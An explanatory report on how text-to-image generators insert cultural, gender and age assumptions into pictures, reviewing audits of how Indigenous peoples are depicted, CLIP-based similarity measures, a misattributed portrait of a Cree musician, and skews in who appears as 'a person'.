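# Subtle Cultural Assumptions in AI-Generated Images

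## What is a cultural assumption in a generated image?

An image generator makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. No prompt describes everything in a picture, so the generator adds the remaining details. A cultural assumption is a detail the generator adds based on an idea of how a group of people looks, dresses or lives.

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) requested images of an American at work, then added the word "Indigenous" to the same request. The first prompt produced people at office desks, busy with paper or computers. The second produced people in traditional headgear and ornaments, working with sticks and twigs in the countryside. Neither prompt mentioned desks, sticks or headgear.

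Researchers have found similar assumptions about gender, nationality, disability and even kitchens. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

Any prompt of reasonable length omits most of what a picture shows, so even a better-written prompt leaves details for the model to fill in. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car". A reader can understand the phrase without thinking of any country, but a picture of it has to include particular banknotes and a steering wheel on the left or the right. Breakfast, pets and weddings raise the same difficulty. Where the prompt gives no guidance, Hutchinson and his co-authors expected a model to fall back on whatever tended to appear together in its training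 data.

### From prompt to picture

Developers train image generators on millions of captioned pictures. A model can learn only the distinctions that its pictures and captions show. In *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan point out that Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular people and place, and that a caption may not record which group a picture comes from. They saw one generator put a Papuan headdress on a figure meant to be an elderly First Nations man. They call this "cultural flattening".

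Most of the generators that researchers have examined internally are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and teach the model to predict that noise so that the model can subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A separate component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers that steer every step.

The unrequested details take shape during this process. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal state partway through. For the prompt "capital letter a", the question was what colour the letter would be, and the answer was dark green. At step 6 of 28, the language model answered better than a vision model given the unfinished picture.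 Its answers about things the prompt left out tended to improve as the picture developed, while its answers about things the prompt named were about equally good at every stage. The experiment covered one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and another language model marked the answers.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed prompts during generation to find out when different features of an image become fixed. They started with one prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway to "a realistic photo of an old person", and checked whether the change still took effect. Across five models, style, season and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories in the middle or later. Unusual combinations, such as a male cashier or a female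 football player, had to enter the prompt sooner than the more common pairings.

Some evidence also suggests that a generator handles unrequested details in different parts of the model from requested ones. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated many pictures from prompts like "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label the gender in each, and tested which of the model's layers best predicted that label. Layers that relate parts of the picture to one another predicted it better than layers that bring in the text. The team could shift the gender, age and race of the people drawn by altering only two to four of the most predictive layers, so the correlation is unlikely to be an accident.

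These findings may not apply to every product. OpenAI (2025) describes its older DALL·E as a diffusion model, but the image generation it built into ChatGPT that year as autoregressive, meaning that it generates the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. In 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 added what OpenAI calls a thinking mode, which uses reasoning and tools to improve the image. In some systems, a language model also rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated, often without the user seeing the new version. An assumption can therefore enter through the captions, the text encoder, the image generation process or the rewritten prompt, and viewers can't tell which from the finished picture.

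### Comparing pictures with numbers

Much of the evidence on cultural assumptions depends on measuring how alike two pictures are. The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a picture or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, researchers calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

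The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A photograph of a face is (3, 4), the text "a photo of a person" is (4, 3), and the text "a photo of a kitchen" is (4, −3). The face and the person text score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The face and the kitchen text score (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

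A picture and a text can be compared in this way only if the same system produces both embeddings. The best-known model that does this is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Several versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP as their text encoder, and many audits use it to measure the pictures they study. Audits are studies that generate large numbers of pictures under fixed conditions and count what they show.

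Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to score how similar pictures were to each other. Two pictures that differed in both clothing and background scored 0.37, and two that differed only in background scored 0.91. If pictures of people from one country keep scoring high against each other while the activity changes from cooking to golf, the clothes are probably not changing with the activity. The team argues that using CLIP adds no new bias, since Stable Diffusion already contains CLIP. This is only partly reassuring, because CLIP may fail to detect a bias that it shares with Stable Diffusion.

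Embeddings can also show a generator's defaults. Stanford computer scientist Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and her colleagues compared pictures of doors. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports that, in the embeddings, doors generated with no location in the prompt were closer to North American doors than to doors in Asia or Africa.

### Defaults, stereotypes and persistence

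A default is what the generator shows when the prompt leaves a feature open. A good test prompt is "a wedding cake", an example from *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), which suggests that the result may always be the tall, tiered, white cake of one culture. The paper calls an attribute that the prompt did not imply an "attribute hallucination". Taken literally, this definition covers nearly every picture, since a cake has to be some colour. A single white cake is therefore not evidence of a default, and the test is to run the prompt many times and count how often the same feature appears. In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) did this with household objects in an early version of Stable Diffusion and found that 96 percent of the kitchens and all of the backyards were North American in style.

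A visual stereotype enters an image when the prompt names a group. To find one, a researcher needs to compare images from two prompts that differ only in that name, such as "an American man with his car" and "an Ethiopian man with his car". In tests by Bianchi and colleagues, the American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's was broken-down. The opening example makes the same kind of comparison, with "Indigenous" as the only change. Without the comparison, a researcher couldn't rule out that the generator usually produces broken-down cars.

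Persistence is a stronger effect, in which a feature stays even when the prompt contradicts it. Ghosh and colleagues ran prompts such as "An Indigenous American wearing a cap" 25 times each. Prompts for an American with no further label produced baseball caps, but those for an Indigenous American still produced feathered headgear. Bianchi's team had found that "a white poor person" similarly produced faces that kept a darker skin tone and only gained blue eyes.

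A user can often change a default by adding a word to the prompt, and can try to avoid a stereotype by describing the clothes or the car. Persistence means that the description has failed, so the problem is no longer how the model fills gaps in the prompt. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* puts errors in drawing a requested detail in a separate category, "attribute misalignment".

Researchers do not always distinguish the effects. Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism as the overuse of a culture's most recognisable features at the expense of accuracy, and they call it persistent when the features remain even if the activity changes. A sombrero on a Mexican playing football fits that definition, but it is weaker evidence than feathers in place of a cap because it does not contradict the prompt.

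### Who counts as a "person"

The linguistic concept of markedness connects defaults and stereotypes. In many pairs of terms, speakers treat one as the ordinary case and label the other. English speakers, for example, say "male nurse" far more often than "female nurse". In generated images, the unmarked group is the one that appears when the prompt doesn't specify a group. Other groups appear when the prompt names them, and they tend to be shown with visible signs of their identity.

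*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) quantifies this idea in CLIP. For each photograph of a white face, the study compares the image's cosine similarity to "a photo of a person" with its similarity to "a photo of a white person", and records how often the plain caption scores higher. It scored higher for 51, 54 and 33 percent of the white faces in three datasets. CLIP therefore does not reliably match white faces to the plain caption, but in two of the three datasets it did so clearly more often than for Black or Asian faces.

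*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of men, women, nonbinary people, and people from named continents and countries. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of light-skinned Western men. Because CLIP was already known to be biased, the study supplemented cosine similarity with ratings of picture pairs on a scale from very similar to very dissimilar.

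### Off rather than offensive

Pictures with these assumptions are hard to object to individually. Some Indigenous Americans do work outdoors with wood, and some wear feathers on certain occasions, so any one of the pictures might fit someone. But if every Indigenous American shown at work has sticks and headgear, the pictures together falsely imply that none of them has a desk job. Ghosh and colleagues make the same observation about Sudan, where white robes and turbans are common because of heat and religion, but people also wear other clothes.

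Such a picture is "off" without being openly insulting. It may look ordinary to a viewer who knows little about the group, but people who know the group are more likely to notice that something is wrong.

Offensive pictures are easier to recognise than subtle cultural assumptions, and a single one is enough for a complaint. An image with a slur written across it is a clear example. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a terrorist" and got brown faces with dark hair and beards, and Ghosh and Caliskan documented sexualised pictures of women from non-Western regions. The boundary between offensive pictures and subtle assumptions is not always sharp. Hutchinson and colleagues note that neither a portrait of a Black woman nor the phrase "an angry person" is offensive by itself, but a generator that produces the portrait when given the phrase may reproduce an old stereotype.

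Companies design their content filters to catch offensive depictions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture, and the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to provoke violations involving sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing, and a remaining category that includes religious figures. A demeaning caricature might fall under hate, but no category covers a headdress in an office or a series of kitchens that all look North American. Adding one would not be enough, because these filters check one image at a time and the problem is how often the same details appear across images.

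Researchers usually discuss the damage as representational harm, which comes from how a group is shown. Allocative harm, by contrast, occurs when a system denies somebody a job, a loan or a service. Ghosh and colleagues take the distinction from a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others, and class exoticism as representational harm. By this definition, a picture can be harmful even if nobody feels insulted, but classifying it as harmful does not show that it changes what viewers believe.

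An omission can also be a cultural assumption. In Ghosh and Caliskan's study, Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "person" from the United States or Australia skewed light-skinned and showed no sign of Indigenous identity. When the prompt specified an Indigenous American, the person appeared in feathers.

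## How do image generators draw Native Americans and other Indigenous people?

Image generators tend to show Indigenous people with feathers or other headgear and painted skin, on bare ground and often with a fire, whatever activity the prompt describes. The most detailed evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who measured how pictures of people from 16 countries changed with the activity in the prompt, then tested the effect of adding the word "Indigenous".

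### Sixteen countries and a baseline

The team took the concept of exoticism from a 2024 study in which Indian users judged how Stable Diffusion depicted Indian culture. The concept draws on Edward Said's account of Orientalism, the Western habit of describing the East through a few supposedly typical features. Exoticism persists when the activity changes, so a single picture of a Mexican in a sombrero isn't enough to show it, and a series is needed.

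To see how far the pattern extended, the team chose 13 countries of the "Global South", a common name for much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania: India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Ethiopia, Tunisia, Sudan, Libya, Venezuela, Colombia, Honduras and Mexico. They compared these with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. A typical prompt was "Person from Libya getting groceries", and others described people at home, at work, cooking, hiking, on a flight or playing sports. Between March and May 2025, the team used Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, a model from 2023, to generate 25 pictures per prompt. They also took extra examples, but no scores, from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's generator from the same year.

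Each country also had a baseline, a set of pictures of a person from that country with no activity in the prompt. The team calculated the cosine similarity between the baseline and the pictures for each activity, then averaged the results. If the baseline shows a Libyan in a robe on a street, a grocery picture with the same robe and street plus a basket should score higher than one of somebody in jeans in a supermarket.

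The average was 0.40 for the three comparison countries and 0.74 for the other 13. Colombia scored lowest of the 13, at 0.63, which was still well above the United Kingdom and Australia, both at 0.42. Papua New Guinea scored highest, at 0.88. The images mostly showed its people shirtless, with colourful face paint and ornaments, even on a flight or at the shops. Other images showed Egyptians cooking and playing golf in the nemes, the headcloth of the pharaohs, or among other reminders of ancient Egypt.

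Similarity to the baseline, from Ghosh and colleagues:

| Person from | Hiking | Cooking | At home | At work | Average of all activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Honduras | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sudan | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

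The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes. The main text describes 25 pictures per prompt, while an appendix describes 480 prompts run twice each, for 960 pictures. An average over two pictures is much less reliable than one over 25. Still, no country in one group scored close to any country in the other, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Clothing or background?

Ghosh and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that people wear the same outfit whatever they are doing. But CLIP compares whole pictures, so similar faces, poses, lighting or surroundings could also raise the score.

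Their examples only partly settle this. The pair with the same clothes and different backgrounds scored 0.91, which suggests that a new background need not lower the score much. They give no example of a pair with the same background and different clothes. If that pair also scored around 0.9, a high score could reflect either matching clothes or matching backgrounds.

Other research gives reason for caution. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) placed objects against 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens, and tested whether CLIP could still recognise them. Accuracy hardly changed for some objects and fell by more than 50 percent for others. Recognising an object is different from comparing two pictures, but the result shows that the background's influence varies greatly with the subject. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie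 and colleagues, 2026) trained separate versions of CLIP to match pictures of cars by colour, by viewpoint or by background. Ordinary CLIP combines all three in a single score.

The scores by activity raise the same doubt. "At home" had the highest score of any activity for seven of the 13 countries, including Honduras and Papua New Guinea, but the lowest for the United States and the United Kingdom. People can wear almost anything at home, so clothing doesn't obviously explain the difference. The baseline pictures of Hondurans may already have shown a house or a village, in which case asking for a home would change little.

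A useful control would have been to measure how similar the baseline pictures were to one another. If Stable Diffusion draws Americans with more varied faces and clothes even in the baseline pictures, their scores will be lower even if the activity has no effect. The team checked by hand for people in similar clothes of different colours, which might have lowered a score misleadingly, and found none. This check would not catch a score that was high because of the background.

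The scores therefore show that pictures of people from the 13 countries changed less when the activity changed. The team judged by eye that the clothes stayed the same, and the published examples, such as a sombrero on a football pitch, support this.

### Adding the word "Indigenous"

Ghosh and colleagues give no scores for Indigenous Americans or Indigenous Australians. They generated 25 pictures per prompt and judged them by eye. Besides the feathers in place of caps and the sticks in place of desks, they found a difference in how politics was drawn. Prompts for Americans "in Parliament" produced people seated in an official chamber, while prompts for Indigenous Americans produced people around a fire. "Parliament" is an odd word for the American legislature, but it was in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference. Australians were also shown socialising in an apartment, while Indigenous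 Australians sat on the ground outdoors.

Judging by eye works well enough here because a feathered headdress is easy to recognize. But the paper does not report how many of the 25 pictures in each set had the headdress, so a reader can't tell whether it appeared always or nearly always. The four authors all grew up in India, and they write that their experience doesn't allow them to identify details specific to particular Indigenous peoples, so they couldn't tell whether any real nation wears a headdress like the ones pictured.

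The team knew India much better and found similar differences within that country. In the images, a college professor from the privileged Brahmin caste sat in a classroom, while a professor from the oppressed Dalit community taught outdoors with students on the ground. A Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, and a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap. The team selected these examples and again gave no counts.

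In May 2024, for *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov entered 55 short prompts into the then-current versions of Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL·E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney, and collected about 700 images. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI produced a suburban brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it produced a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with dotted art motifs on the walls and a fire pit in front. All five generators showed this contrast. None of the pictures of Australian mothers showed a First Nations woman unless the prompt asked for one.

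Ghosh and Caliskan measured a similar omission in Stable Diffusion in 2023. The model's pictures of a "person from Oceania" closely resembled its pictures of a person from Australia (similarity score 0.77) but not those of a person from Papua New Guinea (0.31), according to the University of Washington (2023).

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Leaver and Srdarov repeated the house prompts in ChatGPT. They again got a brick suburban home for the Australian and a hut in the outback for the Aboriginal Australian, with dot painting in the sky and a fire. They got only one picture per prompt, so the test shows that the problem could still occur, but not how often.

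Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test of the 2026 generators, so it is unknown whether the newest models still put feathers on an office worker. The closest study is *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which collected 51,300 images from 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Its prompts used 14 demographic terms, such as "White", "East Asian", "Nigerian" and "Korean", but did not include "Native American" or "Indigenous".

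### One look for hundreds of nations

The feathered headdresses known as war bonnets belong mainly to peoples of the Great Plains, such as the Lakota, who wear them as an honour and on formal occasions. A generator that adds one to any Native American in any situation applies one region's dress to a whole continent and treats ceremonial clothing as everyday wear.

Shane Balkowitsch, a photographer in North Dakota, made the first of these complaints in Native Max Magazine's *Native Fashion in AI* (2023). He said that generators combine everything they have learned about Native Americans into one image and lose the differences between tribes. The US government recognised 574 tribes at the time, including fishing peoples of the Pacific coast and farming peoples of the Southwest, whose dress and houses have little in common with those of the Plains.

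The magazine also tested a free application called Imagine. It asked for an Oglala Lakota beaded evening gown on a Native American fashion model, and at first got blonde, white-looking women in headdresses. After the tester told the application to exclude blonde people and headdresses, it produced thin models with stereotypical features, many of whom looked to the tester as if they came from the High Plains. The Oglala Lakota are a Plains people, so that look was reasonable for this prompt. The first images were a clearer failure, because they showed headdresses on women who did not look Native American.

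The settings can be wrong too. Huts, open fires and sepia portraits place living people in the past.

### Portraits, Curtis and the Western

The "Indian" in generated images is much older than the technology. In the late 19th century, European photographers sold small studio portraits, called *cartes de visite*, of colonised peoples. The photographers typically staged these pictures and supplied props to produce an "authentic native" (Hellmann, 2025, *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*).

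Edward Curtis, the best-known photographer of Native Americans in the United States, published *The North American Indian* in 20 volumes between 1907 and 1930. He opened it with a picture of Navajo riders moving away into the dark, titled *The Vanishing Race*. In the published print of another picture, *In a Piegan Lodge*, he removed a clock that stood between two seated men, hiding evidence that they lived in the 20th century.

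Curtis photographed more than 80 peoples, however, and their clothing varied, so old photographs alone do not explain why generators so often draw Native Americans as Plains people. Westerns help explain it. Soeder (2019), in *Vanishing Images?*, describes the genre's standard "Indian Warrior" as a Plains man on horseback, usually in leather and feathers. In the story of westward expansion, he is the opponent, and his culture is bound to disappear. According to Soeder, such narratives make a modern Native identity seem impossible.

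Soeder found the same conventions in much later material. In 2014, Native Americans and ranchers protested together in Washington against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Tipis and picturesque "Indians" dominated the news pictures, and articles presented the partnership as a surprising alliance between old enemies. The protesters had used some of this imagery themselves to attract the press. Even recent photographs by and of Native Americans can therefore strengthen the association between the word and the costume. Soeder also points out that Native Americans appear so rarely in mainstream media that the few images in circulation have unusual influence.

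It is not known how much each of these sources contributes to a particular generator. Hellmann thinks the training data very likely includes photographs from online archives and museum collections, often with little explanation of how they came about, but developers have not disclosed enough to confirm this. Generated images also differ from historical portraits. KMWorld's *When AIs eyes are smiling* describes an essay by the writer jenka, who compared AI-generated "selfies" of smiling Native American leaders with real portraits from the mid-1800s, in which nobody smiles. The generator had given historical subjects a modern American expression.

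### "A Māori in the 1860s"

Hellmann found the style of old studio portraits again in Sora, an OpenAI generator, in research he described in October 2025. He asked for scenes from New Zealand between the 1700s and the 1860s, and kept the prompts short so that Sora would have to supply the details. "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia portrait of a dignified man in a cloak against a plain backdrop. Repeating a prompt gave nearly identical pictures.

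Hellmann's main concern is that the portrait omits the conflict of the 1860s, when colonial forces were trying to impose British authority and confiscate land, and Māori communities resisted both politically and with arms. Sora's picture for "New Zealand in the 1700s" also left out important features of Māori life. It showed a steep forested valley in golden light with a few small Māori figures, but no food gardens and no *pā*, the fortified settlements of the period. Hellmann compares it to 19th-century landscape paintings that presented the country as empty and so made colonisation look justified. *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, Scimex's short notice of the published study, reports that, overall, the pictures made Māori life before colonisation look unchanging and colonisation itself look peaceful.

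The portrait is weaker evidence than the valley because many surviving photographs from the 1860s are sepia studio portraits, whoever the sitter was. The prompt "a British settler in the 1860s" might well have produced one too, but Hellmann's article doesn't describe that comparison. Without it, the sepia and the backdrop could simply be Sora's default for the decade. The missing gardens and fortifications are harder to explain this way, because the prompt was for a country and not for a photograph of a person.

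### Adobe's stock images

Customers can also license AI-generated pictures of Indigenous people from Adobe Stock, which sells licences to images that contributors upload. In March 2025, *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) reported that the site offered numerous generated pictures of "Indigenous Australians", many of whom did not look like Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Some children looked South-East Asian, and one man wore a headband with a Native American-inspired design. Several descriptions used the word "Aborigine", which is outdated and offensive.

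The generated faces and bodies also carried random markings. Okely's *The problem with AI generated images* explains that traditional body markings are unique to each language group and can hold sacred knowledge. Strict rules govern the designs and how people apply them, and an Aboriginal person can't simply make one up. A generated marking is therefore wrong even if it resembles no real design, because it treats meaningful markings as decoration.

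Adobe replied that it continually audits its collections. It said that images not labeled as editorial reflect "the creative vision of its contributors" and that customers should not interpret them as factual. Adobe didn't explain how a customer searching for "Indigenous Australians" would know that the markings in the images mean nothing.

The report on the Adobe case doesn't identify the models or prompts behind the pictures, so it doesn't show how any one generator performs. Similar mistakes do occur when people use a generator directly. *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) reports that early versions of Midjourney responded to "Indigenous Australians" with what appeared to be African tribespeople.

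### The woman who was not Donita Large

In other cases, a generated image replaces a picture of a particular person. Donita Large is a Cree singer-songwriter from Saddle Lake First Nation who lives in Edmonton, Canada. On February 10, 2026, an online news article about her new album, *The Ancestors*, ran with an AI-generated picture of an Indigenous woman under a headline that named Large. The article did not disclose that the picture was AI-generated or that it did not show Large, Native News Online (2026) reported.

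The woman had long black hair, beaded earrings and darker skin than Large. Behind her stood a transparent figure in a beaded headpiece, with rays of light around her head that suggested a headdress. Large called the picture a visual stereotype of what Indigenous people "should" look like, and traced its "default imagery" to Hollywood. She said that instead of celebrating her album, she had to deal with the distress the picture caused.

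The picture failed because it depicted a real woman and did not look like her. It was not openly insulting, and it might have passed without comment as an illustration of an invented character. Whoever chose the image is partly responsible, since a photograph of the woman would have avoided the problem. The model and prompt are unknown.

### Native critics and Native users

Large's objection is about truth and likeness, while other Indigenous critics are more worried about money and control. Kylie Hill, a Waanyi and Kalkadoon artist, told Guenzler that Adobe's images were taking income from real artists, whose work is about their own lives and families. Hannah McGlade, a Noongar human rights expert, said that companies must respect human rights principles and called generated stock images of Indigenous people entirely inappropriate. She thought people should boycott Adobe if it did not act.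 A more accurate picture would not be enough for either of them, and it might compete even more successfully with artists and models.

Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old model and artist from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada, says in *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (O'Malley, 2026) that she already competes with computer-generated models for jobs. Morgan-Banke, who also studies neuroscience, is excited about AI as a tool for analysing data but finds its use in creative work "horrifying".

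Native Americans spent decades countering the stereotypes of old films and television. A new generation of Native technology experts fears that AI is eroding that work, according to the notice for *The growing artificial intelligence threat* (2026), a broadcast of the US radio programme Native America Calling. Anonymous accounts post images and videos that look or sound vaguely Native but have little real connection to any culture, and these posts attract hundreds of thousands of admirers.

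Some Native artists use the generators themselves. Marlena Myles, an artist of Spirit Lake Dakota, Mohegan and Muscogee descent, began experimenting with Midjourney around 2022. She was tired of seeing Native people only in historical settings and wanted to see them on the moon or on the Titanic. In an interview with Native Max Magazine, she called the results AI art, not Native art. She described them as made by "a native person using a tool to express a perspective" and wanted people to label such images clearly. She reasoned that non-Native people have always told fantasies about Native people and will keep doing so, so it makes sense to use the technology and develop protocols for respectful use.

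In *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues describe a "paradox of participation". If Indigenous communities supply data about their lives and knowledge, generators may represent them better, but the communities lose control over that data. If they refuse, the existing Western bias remains. The chapter, whose co-author Melissa Tehee is a citizen of the Cherokee Nation, argues that Native people need a role in building the technology, not only in correcting its output. Otherwise, it warns, these systems will keep presenting Native peoples as existing only in the past.

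Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar position and deliberately do not recommend collecting more data from Indigenous populations, because earlier data collection has harmed marginalised people. This rules out what might look like the simplest remedy, a larger set of photographs with better captions, unless the people photographed decide what goes into the set and who may use it.

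## What does a woman look like when the prompt does not say?

Women in AI-generated images are usually young and slim, with clear skin and neat hair, and they often wear makeup. Some generators draw a woman almost every time the prompt says "a person", while others almost never do.

Audits can therefore measure both the share of pictures that show a woman, P(woman | prompt), and the share of those women who have some feature, such as grey hair, P(grey hair | woman, prompt). A developer could raise the share of women from 20 to 50 percent without changing the share of them who have grey hair.

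### When "a person" is a woman

Stable Diffusion tended to draw "a person" as a man in the University of Washington's 2023 study, but not all newer generators do. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* compared Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the versions available in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each prompt ran 400 times on each model, for 3,200 pictures in all. Women appeared in 61.5 percent of the pictures overall, but the two models differed widely. Gemini drew women in 93.7 percent of its pictures, while GPT drew men in 70.6 percent.

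GPT's result also depended heavily on the wording. Women made up 0.8 percent of its pictures for "a human being", 8 percent for "an individual", 36.2 percent for "a person" and 72.5 percent for "someone". The share of women in Gemini's pictures stayed between 86.5 and 99.5 percent.

A face classifier called DeepFace labeled the people in the images as men or women, and it tends to mistake women for men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that it misclassified about a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3.5's women as men, but none of the men as women. GPT's male majority for "a person" may therefore be smaller than it looks, but an error of that size is unlikely to explain the jump from "a human being" to "someone".

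The study speculates that Google overcorrected for an older male bias and that GPT follows its internet training data more closely. Neither idea explains why the word "someone" produces images of women.

Two other audits cover more generators. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked three popular platforms for a "color portrait photograph of a person" in March and April 2025. They had predicted mostly men, but 73.4 percent of the portraits showed women. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight publicly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Given the basic prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", four models drew mostly men, two mostly women, and two roughly equal numbers of each.

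Share of women in pictures of "a person", for a selection of generators:

| Generator | Women | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 99% | *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* |
| SANA 1.5 | 95% | Wei and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 36% | *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* |
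| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17% | Wei and colleagues |
| Proteus 0.3 | 3% | Wei and colleagues |

The three audits worded their prompts differently, so small gaps in the table mean little. The large gaps show that models from the same developer can differ in whether they draw mostly women or mostly men. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew mostly men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) stated that the model disproportionately produced people who appear "White, female, and youthful" by default. Two years later, Weinmann's team used the same model through Microsoft Bing and found that it drew women and men in nearly equal numbers, while OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1.5 drew more men.

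The language of a prompt can affect the result as much as its wording. Kolors, one of the Chinese models, drew women 46 percent of the time when Wei's team wrote the prompt in English and 0.3 percent of the time when they wrote it in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt did not indicate sex. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop.

The finding that "person means man" was thus about one model and the prompts used with it. To learn whether it holds for another model, researchers have to test that model with several wordings.

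### What the person is doing

The person's sex becomes easier to predict when the prompt adds an activity, an object or a job. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) collected 3,217 everyday prompts, such as a person mowing the lawn. They generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. They removed pictures that had no identifiable person or showed men and women together, which left about 2.3 million. For each prompt, they calculated the share of the remaining pictures that showed women.

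The five models gave similar results. Women appeared in about 88 percent of pictures of baby care, 85 percent for crafts such as crocheting, 83 percent for shopping and for yoga, and 76 percent for baking. The share was 9 percent for computer games, 8 percent for car maintenance, 3 percent for mowing and 2 percent for football.

Objects had a similar effect. A prompt for "a person and" an item of underwear or swimwear produced women 83 percent of the time, and jewellery did so 77 percent of the time. Pillows, silk and other soft furnishings and textiles also produced women more often than men. Vehicles, metal objects, audio equipment and musical instruments all produced men in more than 70 percent of pictures.

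The same division appeared in housework, though less sharply. Women made up 68 percent of the people shown doing laundry and 66 percent of those doing dishes, but only 5 percent of those doing outdoor work. Among money-earning activities, women were the majority in teaching, writing and working with animals. They made up 34 percent of people doing general work and 24 percent of people in pictures about money.

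Some of these figures resemble life in the United States, where the activities came from. Men there do mow more lawns, for example. Other figures do not, and Girrbach's team cites research which found that gamers are less predominantly male than their reputation suggests. About 40 percent of American dentists are women, but three of the five models drew dentists mostly as women, perhaps because nearly all dental hygienists and assistants are women.

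More often, the models left women out of pictures of jobs that women do. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared pictures of doctors in 30 specialties, generated by Deep AI and Microsoft Designer, with NHS England workforce data. Men appeared in 82 percent of the pictures but make up 47 percent of the actual doctors. Neither generator produced any pictures of female general practitioners.

Girrbach's team also replaced "a person" at the start of each prompt with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". This did not significantly change the balance of men and women. The reversal on "someone" may therefore be peculiar to GPT Image 1.5, or it may appear only when the prompt contains no other details.

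One adjective in a prompt can affect the gender of the person drawn more than the noun does. When Weinmann's team changed "a person" to "a competent person", the share of women in the pictures fell from 73.4 to 23.4 percent. Each model made 64 pictures per prompt. The number of women fell from 56 to 0 for Stable Diffusion XL, from 54 to 27 for Midjourney, and from 31 to 18 for DALL·E 3. "A warm person" hardly changed the overall share of women.

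### Almost always under 40

Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight models. Each model produced 1,000 faces for the basic prompt and 1,000 for each of six emotions. With no emotion in the prompt, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80 percent of the faces in six of the models. All eight had too few people over 60.

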